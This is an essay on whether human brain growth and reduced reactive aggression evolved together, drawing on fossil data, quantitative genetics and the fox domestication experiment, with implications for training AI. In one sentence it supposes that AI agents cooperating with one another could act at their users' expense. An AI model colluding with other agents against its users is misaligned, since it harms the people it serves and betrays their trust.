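# Did human intelligence and cooperativeness evolve together, and what does the answer imply for AI?

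## What it would mean for intelligence and cooperation to evolve together

Humans have larger brains than the other great apes and attack members of their own group far less often. Biologists have mostly studied these two differences separately. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, describes a tripling of brain size over the past four million years, from the australopithecines (upright-walking African apes) to modern humans. An average adult woman's brain now weighs about 1.3 kilograms. Wrangham (2019), in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, estimates that aggressive conflict within human groups is roughly a hundredth to a thousandth as frequent as in wild chimpanzees and bonobos.

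Whether the two changes were related is an open question. The only species known to have reached human intelligence also became tolerant and helpful by the standards of apes, which might be a reason to expect AI systems, which have become much more capable within a few years, to become more cooperative as well. Even if the two changes were related in humans, the implications for AI would depend on what linked them. If the link depended on some peculiarity of primate genes, AI developers could learn almost nothing from it. The human case would be much better evidence if intelligence makes cooperation beneficial for any agent that lives among other intelligent agents.

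### The traits

*Cognitive expansion* means the growth of brain size and mental ability in the human lineage. The step from striking a sharp flake off a stone to fixing that flake onto a spear would be a small example. Researchers usually use brain size as a rough proxy for the mental ability of extinct species because they can estimate it from fossil skulls. They have often corrected brain size for body size before comparing species, but Grabowski (2016) notes in *Bigger Brains Led to Bigger Bodies?* that several later studies suggest absolute brain size or the number of neurons in the neocortex (the brain's outer layer) predicts cognitive ability better.

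*Prosociality* is a disposition to act for the benefit of others, and it covers tolerance, helping and sharing. A hunter who gives meat to an unrelated family is acting prosocially. Much of this behaviour benefits members of one's own group. In *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, Wrangham (2021) calls this pattern "groupishness" and includes in it concern for fairness and reputation, and the acceptance and enforcement of a moral code.

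*Reactive aggression* is impulsive, emotional violence in response to a threat or frustration. *Proactive aggression* is planned violence in pursuit of a goal. *The Short-Term Influence of Sibling Proactive and Reactive Aggression*, a 2026 paper, gives the examples of a child who strikes back after being teased (reactive) and a child who uses force to dominate other children (proactive). Planer's *The Goodness Paradox*, a review of Wrangham's 2019 book of the same name, calls reactive aggression "hot" and proactive aggression "cold".

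Humans are less reactively aggressive than chimpanzees, and closer to bonobos in this respect, but share chimpanzees' strong propensity for proactive aggression, according to Wrangham's *Two types of aggression in human evolution* (2018). Wrangham, a primatologist, told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that natural selection can change the two independently, and that people can breed rats with more proactive and less reactive aggression. The two are probably less separate than this suggests. *Maladaptive Aggression*, a clinical paper, treats them as partly overlapping, and an ambush planned for a week to avenge an insult plainly has features of both. Still, the claim that humans became less violent is at best true of reactive aggression.

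Low reactive aggression also distinguishes tame animals, and Wrangham traces the comparison of humans with domesticated animals back more than 2,000 years. Biologists now call the evolutionary version of this idea *self-domestication*, meaning evolution towards lower reactive aggression without a breeder. In *Self-Domestication and Human Evolution* (2020), Benítez-Burraco, Clay and Kempe trace this version to Darwin, though he had doubts about it. In *The Descent of Man*, he called it an error to speak of man as "far more domesticated" than any other animal, because nobody had ever controlled human breeding for long.

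### Low aggression, altruism and coordination

Everyday English uses "cooperative" for several traits that don't always occur together. A sheep is low in reactive aggression and tolerates dozens of neighbours at close quarters, but it does nothing to help them. Biologists call an act altruistic if it lowers the actor's own reproductive success and raises someone else's. LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of wild turkeys, among which a subordinate male often helps a dominant one, in many cases his full brother, to court females. The helper fathers about 0.9 fewer offspring than a solitary male does, and the dominant partner fathers about 6.1 more. Full brothers share half their genes, so the brother's extra offspring are genetically equivalent to 0.5 × 6.1, or about 3, of the helper's own. This exceeds the 0.9 he loses, so the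 habit can spread. Part of the help is keeping rival groups of males away from the females, so an animal can be altruistic toward its partner and still be aggressive toward others.

Coordination is the skill of fitting one's actions to those of others in pursuit of a common goal, which can be murder. Half a dozen men who agree on a victim, keep the plan secret and attack together without getting hurt have coordinated extremely well. Chimpanzees also fight side by side, but they are not gentle within their own groups. Wrangham points out that they have both violent alpha males and the most lethal conflict between groups known in any non-human primate.

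He therefore sorts the explanations of human docility into direct ones, which address the fall in aggression itself, and indirect ones, which were meant to explain why cooperation rose. Five of the nine he reviews are indirect. Less aggression makes cooperation easier, so explaining one may help explain the other. But a theory of why people share food doesn't explain what happened to the strongest and most violent man in the camp, who could simply take it.

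Describing an AI as cooperative requires the same care. A chatbot that never threatens its user might not give up part of its own score so that another agent gains, and neither behavior guarantees that it can split a programming job with nine copies of itself. A claim about *cooperativeness*, an agent's readiness to act for shared benefit, should also specify whom the agent cooperates with: other AI agents, users, developers or people in general. This matters because AI agents that cooperate smoothly with one another could be doing so at their users' expense.

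### Four meanings of "evolved together"

The claim that intelligence and prosociality evolved together could mean any of four things, and writers on the subject do not always say which.

Some genetic variants might raise both intelligence and prosociality, in which case selection on either trait would also change the other. Geneticists call this shared inheritance a *genetic correlation*. LibreTexts describes an example in the medium ground finch, one of Darwin's finches. Of 634 birds that researchers measured in 1976, only 15 per cent survived to 1977, and the survivors were heavier than average, with longer and deeper bills. When the researchers separated the effects of the three traits statistically, they found selection for weight and bill depth and, if anything, slight selection against long bills. Average bill length still rose from 10.63 to 10.95 millimetres, because bill length is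 genetically correlated with weight (0.95) and depth (0.9). Two traits can also be genetically correlated without any gene affecting both. When a researcher bred guppies for more orange males, the females' preference for orange also rose, probably because females who like orange mate with orange males and their offspring inherit both the colour and the preference.

Or one trait could create selection for the other. In Wrangham's theory, language let men conspire to execute violent individuals, which selected against reactive aggression. He adds a feedback loop, in which greater tolerance, better language and more conformity made the next conspiracy easier to organise. Tolerance could also create selection for intelligence. In a tolerant group, the young can watch skilled adults from close by, so a brain that is good at learning brings more benefit for the energy it uses.

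A third possibility is that the same environment selected for both traits, without either trait influencing the other. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm suggested that bad weather in the middle Pleistocene, hundreds of thousands of years ago, made hunting so unreliable that groups had to share food. The same weather might also have favored people who were clever at finding other food.

Finally, human intelligence and gentleness may have evolved one after the other in the same lineage, as unrelated changes. Brains grew over four million years, and Wrangham dates the selection against reactive aggression to roughly the last 300,000.

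What follows for AI depends heavily on which of these is true. If one trait simply evolved after the other, we have no reason to expect capable AI to be cooperative. If the two traits share genes, we still have no reason to expect it, unless training happens to link capability and cooperativeness in a comparable way. If a common environment favored both traits, the same would happen in AI only if developers train it in environments that reward both. The most hopeful case is that intelligence itself creates selection for cooperation, but even then someone has to do the selecting, as the executioners do in Wrangham's account.

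### The breeder's equation

Quantitative genetics, the study of traits such as height that many genes affect, has an equation for how several traits respond to selection at once. It is the multivariate breeder's equation:

```
R = G β
```

R is the list of changes in the traits' averages from one generation to the next. β, the selection gradient, gives for each trait how much relative fitness (reproductive success compared with the population's average) changes when that trait alone increases and the others stay fixed. G is a matrix. Its diagonal holds the heritable variance of each trait, and the other entries hold the genetic covariances between traits. Written out for two traits, this becomes:

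```
change in intelligence  = (variance of intelligence × selection on intelligence)
                        + (covariance × selection on prosociality)

change in prosociality  = (covariance × selection on intelligence)
                        + (variance of prosociality × selection on prosociality)
```

Suppose that both traits come in units of their genetic standard deviation. Each then has a genetic variance of 1, and the covariance equals the genetic correlation. Let selection act on intelligence alone, with a gradient of 0.5, while prosociality makes no difference to fitness. (A gradient of 0.5 is severe. It is about what the finches went through for weight, 0.477, and bill depth, 0.528, in a year that most of them did not survive.) The result for one generation depends on the covariance:

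| Genetic covariance | Change in intelligence | Change in prosociality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.5 | +0.15 |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| −0.3 | +0.5 | −0.15 |

If the covariance between intelligence and prosociality is −0.3, the population becomes more intelligent and less prosocial, even though there is no selection against prosociality. Keeping prosociality constant would require direct selection of 0.15 in its favour, and intelligence would then rise by only 0.455.

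Researchers who study fossils face the reverse problem. They can at best observe the changes, and they want to infer the selection behind them. Suppose they knew that intelligence had risen by 0.5 and prosociality by 0.15. Solving the equation for β gives no selection on prosociality if the covariance was 0.3, selection of 0.15 if it was 0, and about 0.33 if it was −0.3. All three histories fit the same changes, so researchers cannot choose among them without knowing G.

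Biologists have done this calculation on real animals. Holsinger (2017), in *Selection on multiple characters*, recounts S. J. Arnold's study of garter snakes in California. Inland snakes have about 16 more body vertebrae and 10 more tail vertebrae than coastal ones. Direct selection accounts for 91 per cent of the difference in the body but only 51 per cent of the difference in the tail. The rest of the tail's difference was a side effect of selection on the body.

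Grabowski applied the same reasoning to brain size and body size in human ancestors. Both increased greatly at the transition to *Homo erectus*, and he concludes that selection for larger brains may have produced all of both increases. González-Forero notes that this result assumes that selection on other traits is irrelevant and that G stays constant over very long periods, an assumption that Holsinger also lists among the method's caveats. In González-Forero's own model, which lets the genetic covariances evolve, there is no direct selection for brain size. Brain size increases because it is genetically correlated with the number of mature ovarian follicles, which determines fertility. Since two careful analyses disagree about whether selection acted directly on brain size, claims about past selection on prosociality, which leaves far fewer traces in bone, need a good deal of caution.

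### Evidence that would tell them apart

The direct test for shared genes is to estimate G in a living population, usually from twins or other relatives, and see whether the genes associated with higher intelligence are also associated with more prosocial behaviour. A breeding experiment would be a better test but is out of the question in humans. Even a good estimate from people alive today gives only the current covariance, and its sign could have been different half a million years ago.

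If one trait created selection for the other, the supposed cause should come first. Planer argues that if reactive aggression held cooperation back until about 300,000 years ago, as Wrangham holds, there should be little sign of extensive cooperation before then. But at Gesher Benot Ya'aqov, a site in Israel about 780,000 years old, people kept fires going, butchered animals as large as elephants and ate dozens of kinds of plants, some of which took several steps to prepare. Planer finds this very hard to reconcile with chimpanzee-like tempers, and suggests that aggression began to fall much earlier or that better self-control came first. Finding the right order would not prove much by itself, since unrelated events also happen in some order. We would also want evidence that prosocial individuals left more offspring where intelligence was already high, or that intelligent individuals left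 more offspring where prosociality was already high.

If a common environment drove the evolution of both intelligence and cooperativeness, both traits should track the same environmental variable. Will, Krapp and colleagues (2021), in *Different environmental variables predict body and brain size evolution in Homo*, ran this kind of test on body and brain size, using fossils from the last million years and reconstructions of past climate. Temperature was a major predictor of body size, while other variables predicted brain size. So the two traits seem to have responded to different environmental conditions, even though they belong to the same body and both tended to increase. A similar test for prosociality would need a fossil measure of it, and a good one probably doesn't exist.

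Mere succession, in which one trait simply evolved after the other, is the default conclusion when no test finds a link between them. It is easy to accept too early, because a test can also miss a real link when there is too little data.

All of these tests face a difficulty that González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) describe for brain size alone in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* Human brain expansion happened once, in one lineage, so there is effectively a single data point and no experiment to run. Comparisons among other species are of limited help because a correlation does not show which trait caused the other. If species with larger brains live in larger groups, group life may have selected for larger brains, or brains that grew for some other reason may have made larger groups possible. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles propose building models of the mechanism that predict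 brain and body sizes in kilograms, and keeping whichever model fits the fossils best.

### Two games

Cooperation is easier to test in people alive today and in AI models. Researchers often use games built around a *social dilemma*, a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, but everyone does better if all cooperate than if none do.

The *prisoner's dilemma* is a game for two players. In LibreTexts's version, the police question two suspects separately. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one testifies, that one goes free and the other serves three years. If both testify, each serves two. Each suspect saves a year by testifying, whatever the other does, but both serve longer if they both testify than if they both stay silent. When the game is repeated, a player can use the "tit for tat" strategy of cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's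 last move, which makes cheating much less profitable.

The *public goods game* extends the dilemma to a group. Suppose four players receive 10 tokens each and decide privately how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. Players get back only half a token for each token they put in. If everyone gives everything, each ends with 20 tokens, and if nobody gives anything, each keeps 10. A player who gives nothing while the other three give everything ends with 25.

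Neither game shows why a player cooperates. Someone who cooperates out of kindness makes the same move as someone who expects to lose more later than they would gain by cheating now.

### How developers train language models

The AI systems researchers test in such games are mostly large language models, programs that produce text and whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training begins with *pretraining*, in which the model predicts the next word or word fragment in an enormous collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct one more likely. Because people wrote most of that text, the model learns patterns of human conduct, good and bad, along with facts and languages. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a scoring procedure rates the results, and the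 algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. *Alignment training* is meant to make the system behave as its developers and users intend. It uses example answers and ratings from people or other models, and often reinforcement learning, so the stages overlap. *Capability*, meaning how well a system performs difficult tasks, comes largely from pretraining and from reinforcement learning on such tasks, while alignment training shapes much of the system's conduct towards users. But every stage changes the same parameters, so training for capability can shift cooperativeness in either direction, much as selection on intelligence shifts prosociality whenever the covariance between them is not zero.

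## The order in which large brains and less robust faces appeared

Tolerance should have come before larger brains if it made them worth having, but the two should have increased together if the same genes caused both. Aggression leaves no direct trace in bone, so researchers try to date its decline mostly by looking at faces. Domesticated animals tend to have shorter faces and smaller teeth than their wild relatives. Anthropologists call a heavily built face with a thick brow ridge "robust".

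### Brain volume

*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) compiles measurements of the space inside fossil skulls, which is slightly larger than the brain. In chimpanzees, this space averages 405 ml.

| Group | Approximate age | Mean volume | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million years | 446 ml | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2–1.5 million years | 609 ml | 6 |
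| *Homo ergaster* (early African *Homo erectus*) | 1.6–1.5 million years | 825 ml | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* in Java and China | 1.3 million–110,000 years | 959 ml | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000–200,000 years | 1,227 ml | 6 |
| Jebel Irhoud, Morocco | 315,000 years | 1,375 and 1,467 ml | 2 |
| Neanderthals | 175,000–40,000 years | 1,415 ml | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens* of the last Ice Age | before 12,000 years ago | 1,499 ml | 29 |
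| *Homo sapiens* today | – | 1,330 ml | over 500 |

Average brain size rose by about 880 ml between *Australopithecus afarensis* and people today, and *Homo heidelbergensis* already showed nearly 90 per cent of that increase. These averages are rough because the samples are tiny for most species.

Brain volume grew unevenly. In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021) used 981 skulls from the past ten million years to look for when the rate changed. Until 2.1 million years ago, volume grew by about 7 per cent per million years. The rate then jumped to more than 100 per cent per million years, and about 1.5 million years ago it dropped to roughly 55 per cent.

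Averages like those in the table could have risen because brains grew steadily within each species, or because each new species started with a larger brain that then stayed the same size. Tattersall and colleagues think that most increases coincided with the arrival of new species, and conclude that competition between species is a better explanation than social life within one. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analysed 285 skulls and found instead that brain size relative to body mass rose over time within species. The number of times a lineage had split made no significant difference. Many of the skulls had an uncertain date, species or body mass, so the researchers drew 1,000 random sets of plausible values and paired each set with a different possible family tree.

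Püschel and colleagues have the stronger case. When a species has only four or six skulls, the size of a jump depends heavily on which skulls one assigns to which species, and their result held under other assignments. They also found that brain size increased faster within later species, and fastest within Neanderthals. One would expect this if larger brains and a richer social life, or language, kept selecting for each other. But feedback between brains and tools would produce the same acceleration even if no one became gentler.

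### The faces from Jebel Irhoud

Miners found the first skull at Jebel Irhoud, in Morocco, in the early 1960s, and researchers initially thought it was an African Neanderthal about 40,000 years old. In *New fossils from Jebel Irhoud, Morocco*, Hublin, Ben-Ncer and colleagues (2017) describe new finds from the site and report an age of 315,000 years, give or take 34,000. They regard these people as the oldest known members of the *Homo sapiens* line.

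Their faces were short and tucked under the braincase. Because one skull was in fragments, Hublin and colleagues reconstructed its face in nine ways, and all nine fell within the range of recent humans. Neanderthals and older skulls such as Kabwe 1 fell well outside it. The evidence from the brow ridges is less clear, because they protrude on one skull but not on the surviving parts of another, possibly because one was male and the other female.

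Descriptions of the Irhoud fossils differ on the teeth. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* lists small teeth among the traits, along with short faces and reduced brows, and reports that some researchers read the combination as a domestication syndrome, the set of traits said to recur in domesticated mammals. Hublin and colleagues call the teeth "generally very large". The back teeth were smaller than those of older species, but the lower jaw was also very large. So of the three supposed signs of docility, only the short face was fully in place 315,000 years ago. Wrangham's date for the start of self-domestication, about 300,000 years ago, fits the face much better than the teeth.

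Tattersall and colleagues place the Irhoud people on a separate branch from *Homo sapiens*. If they are right, we can learn little from the Irhoud faces about when our own ancestors' faces changed. Other Africans of roughly this period looked different. The Kabwe 1 skull, which is between 300,000 and 125,000 years old according to The Scientist, has one of the largest brow ridges in the fossil record.

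### Later skulls, and what a face can show

Even the modern-looking faces of 315,000 years ago were heavier than the average face today. *Craniofacial Feminization, Social Tolerance, and the Origins of Behavioral Modernity* (Cieri, Churchill and colleagues, 2014) covers the later part of the change. It compares 13 *Homo sapiens* skulls older than 80,000 years with 41 from between 38,000 and 10,000 years ago and 1,367 twentieth-century skulls from 30 populations (Duke Today, *Society Bloomed With Gentler Personalities and More Feminine Faces*, 2014). Brian Hare, one of the researchers, and Vanessa Woods report in Scientific American's *Humans Evolved to Be Friendly* that brow ridges in skulls from after 80,000 years ago projected 40 per cent less on average than in older skulls, and that faces were 10 per cent shorter and 5 per cent narrower.

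Cieri and colleagues connect lighter faces with the spread of art and advanced tools about 50,000 years ago. They argue that people who lived closer together and learned from one another had to tolerate one another, and that lower aggression changed their faces. But the samples include no skulls from between 80,000 and 38,000 years ago, so faces could have become lighter well before the new tools spread, or well after. The older group also has only 13 individuals.

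The inference from faces to behaviour relies on testosterone. People with more testosterone during puberty grow thicker brow ridges and longer faces, which is partly why men's faces differ from women's. Testosterone also influences aggression. A population with less robust faces may therefore have had less testosterone acting on both its bones and its behaviour. Hare points out that testosterone rises strongly at puberty in male chimpanzees but not in male bonobos, which are less aggressive and have almost no brow ridge.

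This reasoning is weak at each step. According to Duke Today, the researchers could not tell from the bones whether people had less testosterone or fewer receptors for it. If only the receptors in bone changed, and not those in the brain, faces would become less robust with no effect on temper. Hare and Woods write in Scientific American that testosterone does not directly cause human aggression. The comparison of chimpanzees with bonobos involves just two species, which differ in many other ways.

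The most direct check is whether face shape is associated with aggression in people whose behaviour we know. *Lack of Support for the Association between Facial Shape and Aggression*, a 2013 study using data from populations around the world, found no support for a link. It places the idea in a long line of attempts to read character from the head, from Gall's phrenology to Lombroso's theory that criminals had primitive features. A heavy face may look threatening, but that impression varies between societies. Jankowiak and Penton-Voak (2014), in *Human Preferences For Sexually Dimorphic Faces May Be Evolutionary Novel*, report that people in more urban and developed societies are much more inclined to see masculine men as aggressive.

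Faces could also have become less robust for reasons unrelated to temperament. An older theory held that robust faces withstood heavy biting by people who used their front teeth as tools. McCall (2025), in *Hominin Population Structure, Mating Systems, and Intrasexual Competition*, gives biomechanical reasons to doubt this and instead proposes that population density affected how fiercely men competed for mates. He also reports that early *Homo sapiens* skulls from sites such as Omo and Qafzeh were much more robust than recent ones, and that faces kept getting less robust into the Holocene, the roughly 12,000 years since the last Ice Age. A single event 300,000 years ago does not obviously explain a change that was still under way 10,000 years ago.

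### The timing test

Suppose, despite all this, that lighter faces do indicate lower aggression. The order is then fairly clear. Brains had reached about their present volume by the time of the Irhoud skulls, and faces became lighter at around that time and afterwards. DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues (2023), in *Human brains have shrunk*, find no upward or downward trend in the brain volume of *Homo sapiens* between 300,000 and 12,000 years ago, the period that includes the changes Cieri and colleagues measured. (Püschel and colleagues do find growth within *Homo sapiens*, but relative to body mass.)

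DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues put average brain size at 1,458 ml for Ice Age *Homo sapiens*, from 136 skulls, and 1,459 ml for late Neanderthals, from 14. Yet Neanderthal faces were large, robust and projecting. Tattersall and colleagues count at least three lineages in which brains grew larger independently: *Homo erectus* in eastern Asia, Neanderthals in Europe and the ancestors of *Homo sapiens* in Africa. Only the African lineage evolved the light face of living people. These lineages provide slightly more evidence than a single case would, although they shared ancestors and later interbred.

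The timing counts most heavily against the idea that the same genes affected both brain size and tolerance. If the genetic variants that enlarged brains had also made people more tolerant, the breeder's equation implies that selection for larger brains would have raised tolerance the whole time, and faces should have become lighter as brains grew. But *Homo heidelbergensis* and the Neanderthals had large brains and heavy faces, and in *Homo sapiens* faces changed while brain volume didn't. The idea could still be right if selection against tolerance cancelled the effect for two million years, or if the genetic correlation appeared only recently. I know of no evidence for either, and in both cases a lineage wouldn't automatically become gentler as it became more intelligent.

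This order also counts against the idea that tolerance came first and made larger brains worthwhile, at least as an explanation of most of the growth in brain size. The idea that a common environment favoured both traits fits somewhat better. The bad weather Boehm had in mind came in the middle Pleistocene, when brains were still growing and the first short faces appeared, so it could have favoured both traits during that period. But it can't explain the earlier doubling of brain size.

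The timing is largely consistent with two possibilities. The first is that intelligence may have created selection for tolerance, since large brains appeared before less robust faces. But Neanderthals had large brains and robust faces, so a large brain was not enough to produce a less robust face, and the theory needs another factor. Wrangham proposes language, but McCall points out that many researchers think Neanderthals had language too. The second possibility is that one change followed the other without being caused by it, and nothing in the timing counts against this.

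### What volume and faces leave out

Defenders of a closer link can reply that brain volume is a poor measure of ability. *Homo floresiensis*, which was about a metre tall and lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until some 50,000 years ago, had a brain of roughly 430 ml. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, it made sophisticated tools. Tattersall and colleagues attribute the first stone tools to australopithecines, whose brains did not get larger when they began making them. Volume also misses much of what distinguishes a human brain from an ape's. According to Lancaster's *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* (2024), the human cortex has about twice as many neurons as the cortex of other great apes, and each neuron has more branches than in chimpanzees. Skulls don't preserve this branching. Mental ability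 could have kept increasing long after volume levelled off, in which case the increase may have overlapped with the change in faces.

Brain shape gives this reply some support. The Irhoud braincases were long and low, whereas those of living people are round. Hublin and colleagues found that early *Homo sapiens* skulls approach the modern shape roughly in order of age, and that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, grew in proportion with the rest in modern humans but not in Neanderthals. *Did Our Species Evolve in Subdivided Populations across Africa* infers that brain shape, and possibly brain function, evolved within our species, but nobody knows what a rounder brain does better. Hare and Woods take the same round skull as a sign of more serotonin and hence of friendliness. Until someone can show which reading is correct, the shape is poor evidence for either intelligence or tolerance,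 and it should not be counted as evidence for both.

The other reply is that tolerance rose earlier without affecting faces. Hare and Woods note in Scientific American that Neanderthals buried their dead and cared for the sick and injured. This behavior and the shared work at Gesher Benot Ya'aqov 780,000 years ago make it hard to believe that prosociality began with less robust faces. They are weaker evidence about reactive aggression, since a group can care for its injured and still have members who fly into rages. Injuries are also hard to interpret. McCall describes a Neanderthal from Shanidar, in Iraq, with a rib wound that some researchers attribute to a thrown weapon. The wound cannot show whether the attacker lost his temper or planned an ambush, or even which species he belonged to.

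If tolerance did rise early, it might have increased together with brain size for a million years, so the timing test no longer rules out much. But if we accept this reply, no one can use the faces as evidence, including those who use them to argue that humans domesticated themselves.

### Did brains shrink?

Domesticated mammals usually have smaller brains than their wild relatives, so a recent decrease in human brain size would be another parallel with domestication. DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues estimated that human brains began to shrink only about 3,000 years ago, and that they shrank about fifty times as fast as they had ever grown.

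Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, objected that the data could not support a reduction in brain size about 3,000 years ago. More than half of the skulls came from the last 100 years, and only 23 came from the critical period between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago. Those 23 came from places as far apart as Algeria, England and China, although complex societies arose at different times in different regions. They replaced the individual skulls with one average for each century, so that the recent skulls would not outweigh the rest. They then found no significant change in brain size at or near 3,000 years ago, whether they looked at the past 30,000 years or the past 300,000, and concluded that human brain size was remarkably stable.

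In their reply, DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues removed a disputed nineteenth-century skull collection and added 15 skulls from the critical period. They also criticised the averaging, which gives a century with one unusual skull as much weight as a century with hundreds. Their revised average for recent people is 1,304 ml, about 150 ml below the Ice Age figure. The difference remained significant when they substituted an independent sample of 5,288 skulls with an average of 1,349 ml. They also cited Maciej Henneberg's study of more than 14,000 skulls, which found a fall of 100 to 150 ml during the Holocene.

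It seems likely that human brains have shrunk since the Ice Age, because several independent samples agree on it. The date is much less certain. Comparing Ice Age skulls with modern ones cannot show when the change happened, and 38 skulls are very few for a worldwide claim about four thousand years. Smaller bodies explain only part of the decrease. DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues cite an estimate that losing about 5 kg of body mass would account for just 22 ml. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles's model of brain growth also produces a decrease, but only of about 20 grams, and some 180,000 years ago.

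If selection for tameness caused the shrinkage, brain size and tolerance were negatively linked in recent humans, as in the −0.3 covariance row of the earlier table. DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues reject this explanation because they date the shrinkage to 3,000 years ago, far too late for a process that supposedly began 300,000 or 80,000 years ago. Their objection assumes that this date is right and that self-domestication ended quickly. Since faces kept getting less robust into the Holocene, a slower process could have overlapped with the fall in brain size.

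Smaller brains need not mean lower intelligence either. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* points out that brains shrank by about 10 per cent over the same ten thousand years in which culture and technology advanced. Tattersall and colleagues suggest that thinking in symbols, including words, needs less brain tissue than the older kind of thought. DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues propose instead that people in large societies could rely on knowledge held by others. If so, cooperation affected the evolution of the brain by making a large one less necessary. The support they offer is mainly an analogy with ants, whose brains are built very differently from ours.

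## How selection for tameness changes bodies, brains and behaviour

People who infer gentleness from a light face, or expect gentler animals to have smaller brains, are reasoning from domesticated mammals. But farmers also bred those mammals for meat, wool, speed or looks, so we can't tell from them what selection for tameness does by itself. To isolate its effect, the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, a colour variant of the red fox, in 1959. He chose the parents of each generation only by how they reacted to people.

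### The farm-fox experiment

Belyaev started with 30 males and 100 females, most of them from a commercial fur farm in Estonia. His colleague Trut describes the selection rule in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). Starting when a pup was one month old, an experimenter tested it every month by offering it food by hand and trying to stroke it. When the pup was seven or eight months old, the researchers assigned it to a class. Foxes that fled or bit went into Class III, those that tolerated handling into Class II, and those that wagged their tails and whined at people into Class I. In the sixth generation the researchers had to add a higher class, the "domesticated elite", for pups that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters as a dog would. In later years, usually no more than 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females became parents.

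The elite made up 18 per cent of pups in the tenth generation, 35 per cent in the twentieth and 70 to 80 per cent after 30 to 35 generations. The breeder's equation helps explain this speed. A trait's change per generation equals its heritability (the share of its variation that is genetic) times the amount by which the chosen parents exceed the average. Trut's team found that about 35 per cent of the variation in the foxes' defensive reactions was genetic. If tameness follows a bell curve, the tamest 5 per cent of males and 20 per cent of females will average about 1.7 standard deviations above the population mean, counting the sexes equally. The next generation should then be about 0.35 × 1.7 = 0.6 standard deviations tamer. Ten generations at that rate would make the average fox tamer than practically any founder, although the rate should fall as selection uses up the genetic variation.

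The researchers did not train the foxes, and most lived in cages with little human contact. To test whether pups learned tameness from their mothers, the team moved embryos between tame females and females from a line bred for aggression. The pups behaved like their genetic mothers. Trut recalls in *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations* that tame pups rushed to the cage door to greet people, while their aggressive foster mother growled, grabbed them by the neck and threw them back into the nest.

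Selection also changed the foxes' hormones and development. Ordinary fox pups begin to fear unfamiliar things at six weeks, but pups of the tame line began at nine weeks or later, which gave them longer to get used to people. After 12 generations, the tame foxes' resting level of corticosteroids, hormones that help the body cope with stress, was slightly more than half that of a control group. It had halved again after 28 to 30 generations. The tame foxes' brains also contained more serotonin, which researchers think inhibits aggression.

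White patches appeared in the coat between the eighth and tenth generations, followed by floppy ears and curled tails. After 15 to 20 generations, some foxes had shorter legs and tails, or jaws that didn't meet properly. Trut also reports that snouts became shorter and wider, and that male skulls became more like female ones. These changes resemble the domestication syndrome, and Belyaev had predicted them. He thought the genes that control an animal's hormones and brain chemistry also control the timing of its development, so selection on behaviour would alter the body as well. Most of the new traits remained rare, though, with frequencies ranging from a few foxes in ten thousand to a few in a hundred.

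### Fox pups and human gestures

Nobody had selected the foxes for any mental skill, so they offered a good test of whether a social skill can improve as a by-product of tameness. Hare, Trut, Wrangham and several colleagues published that test in 2005, and Scientific American's *Did Dogs Gain Their Social Intelligence By Accident?* describes it. An experimenter put food in one of two bowls while pretending to put it in both, then looked and pointed at the bowl with the food. Eleven tame fox pups and eleven dog puppies, all two to four months old, had 18 attempts each. Both groups found the food well above chance and did equally well. Without the gesture, the foxes could not find the food, so they weren't relying on smell.

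Hare and his colleagues then compared tame pups with pups from a control line not bred for tameness. Both groups followed the gesture more often than chance, but the tame pups followed it significantly more often.

This could mean that tame foxes understand people better, or that they are less distracted by fear. An experiment with 17 foxes from each line favours the second explanation. When a person touched one of two toys, the tame foxes tended to choose that toy and the control foxes did not. When an object moved the toy instead, the two lines no longer differed significantly, and the control foxes chose the moved toy more often than they had when a person moved it. So the control foxes could apparently use the cue, but the human hand put them off. Selection seems to have reduced the fear that kept foxes from using a skill they already had.

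In the terms of the breeder's equation, low fear and the use of human gestures had a positive genetic covariance in these foxes. This is the most direct experimental evidence that selection for tameness can improve a social skill that wasn't itself selected for. But the skill is narrow, and the experiments didn't test memory, planning or solving unfamiliar problems. The foxes also got no better at finding the food over 18 attempts. In Air & Space Magazine's *Dogged*, Hare said that the change "has nothing to do with what we think of as major cognitive abilities" and starts with emotional restraint.

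Scientific American nevertheless suggests that human intelligence may have evolved as a by-product of selection against fear and aggression. The foxes give little support for this, because nobody has shown that the tame ones are more intelligent. *The silver fox domestication experiment* (Dugatkin, 2018) describes a chromosome region associated with the foxes' domestication that contains a gene involved in changing the strength of connections between nerve cells, and hence in learning and memory. That is a reason to test whether tame foxes learn better than control foxes, but it doesn't show that they do.

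Individual animals can also gain through experience much of the skill with human gestures that the foxes inherited. According to *Self domestication and the evolution of language*, some dolphins and seals seem to understand that human gestures are meant to communicate. These were typically animals with years of close contact with people.

### The neural crest hypothesis

Belyaev never identified a mechanism connecting tameness with floppy ears, but in 2014 Adam Wilkins, Wrangham and Tecumseh Fitch proposed one involving *neural crest cells*. Early in development, a strip of tissue along the embryo's back folds into a tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord. The neural crest cells lie along the two crests of the fold. They break away from the tube, migrate through the embryo and become many different tissues.

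| Tissue that neural crest cells form | Possible effect of a shortage |
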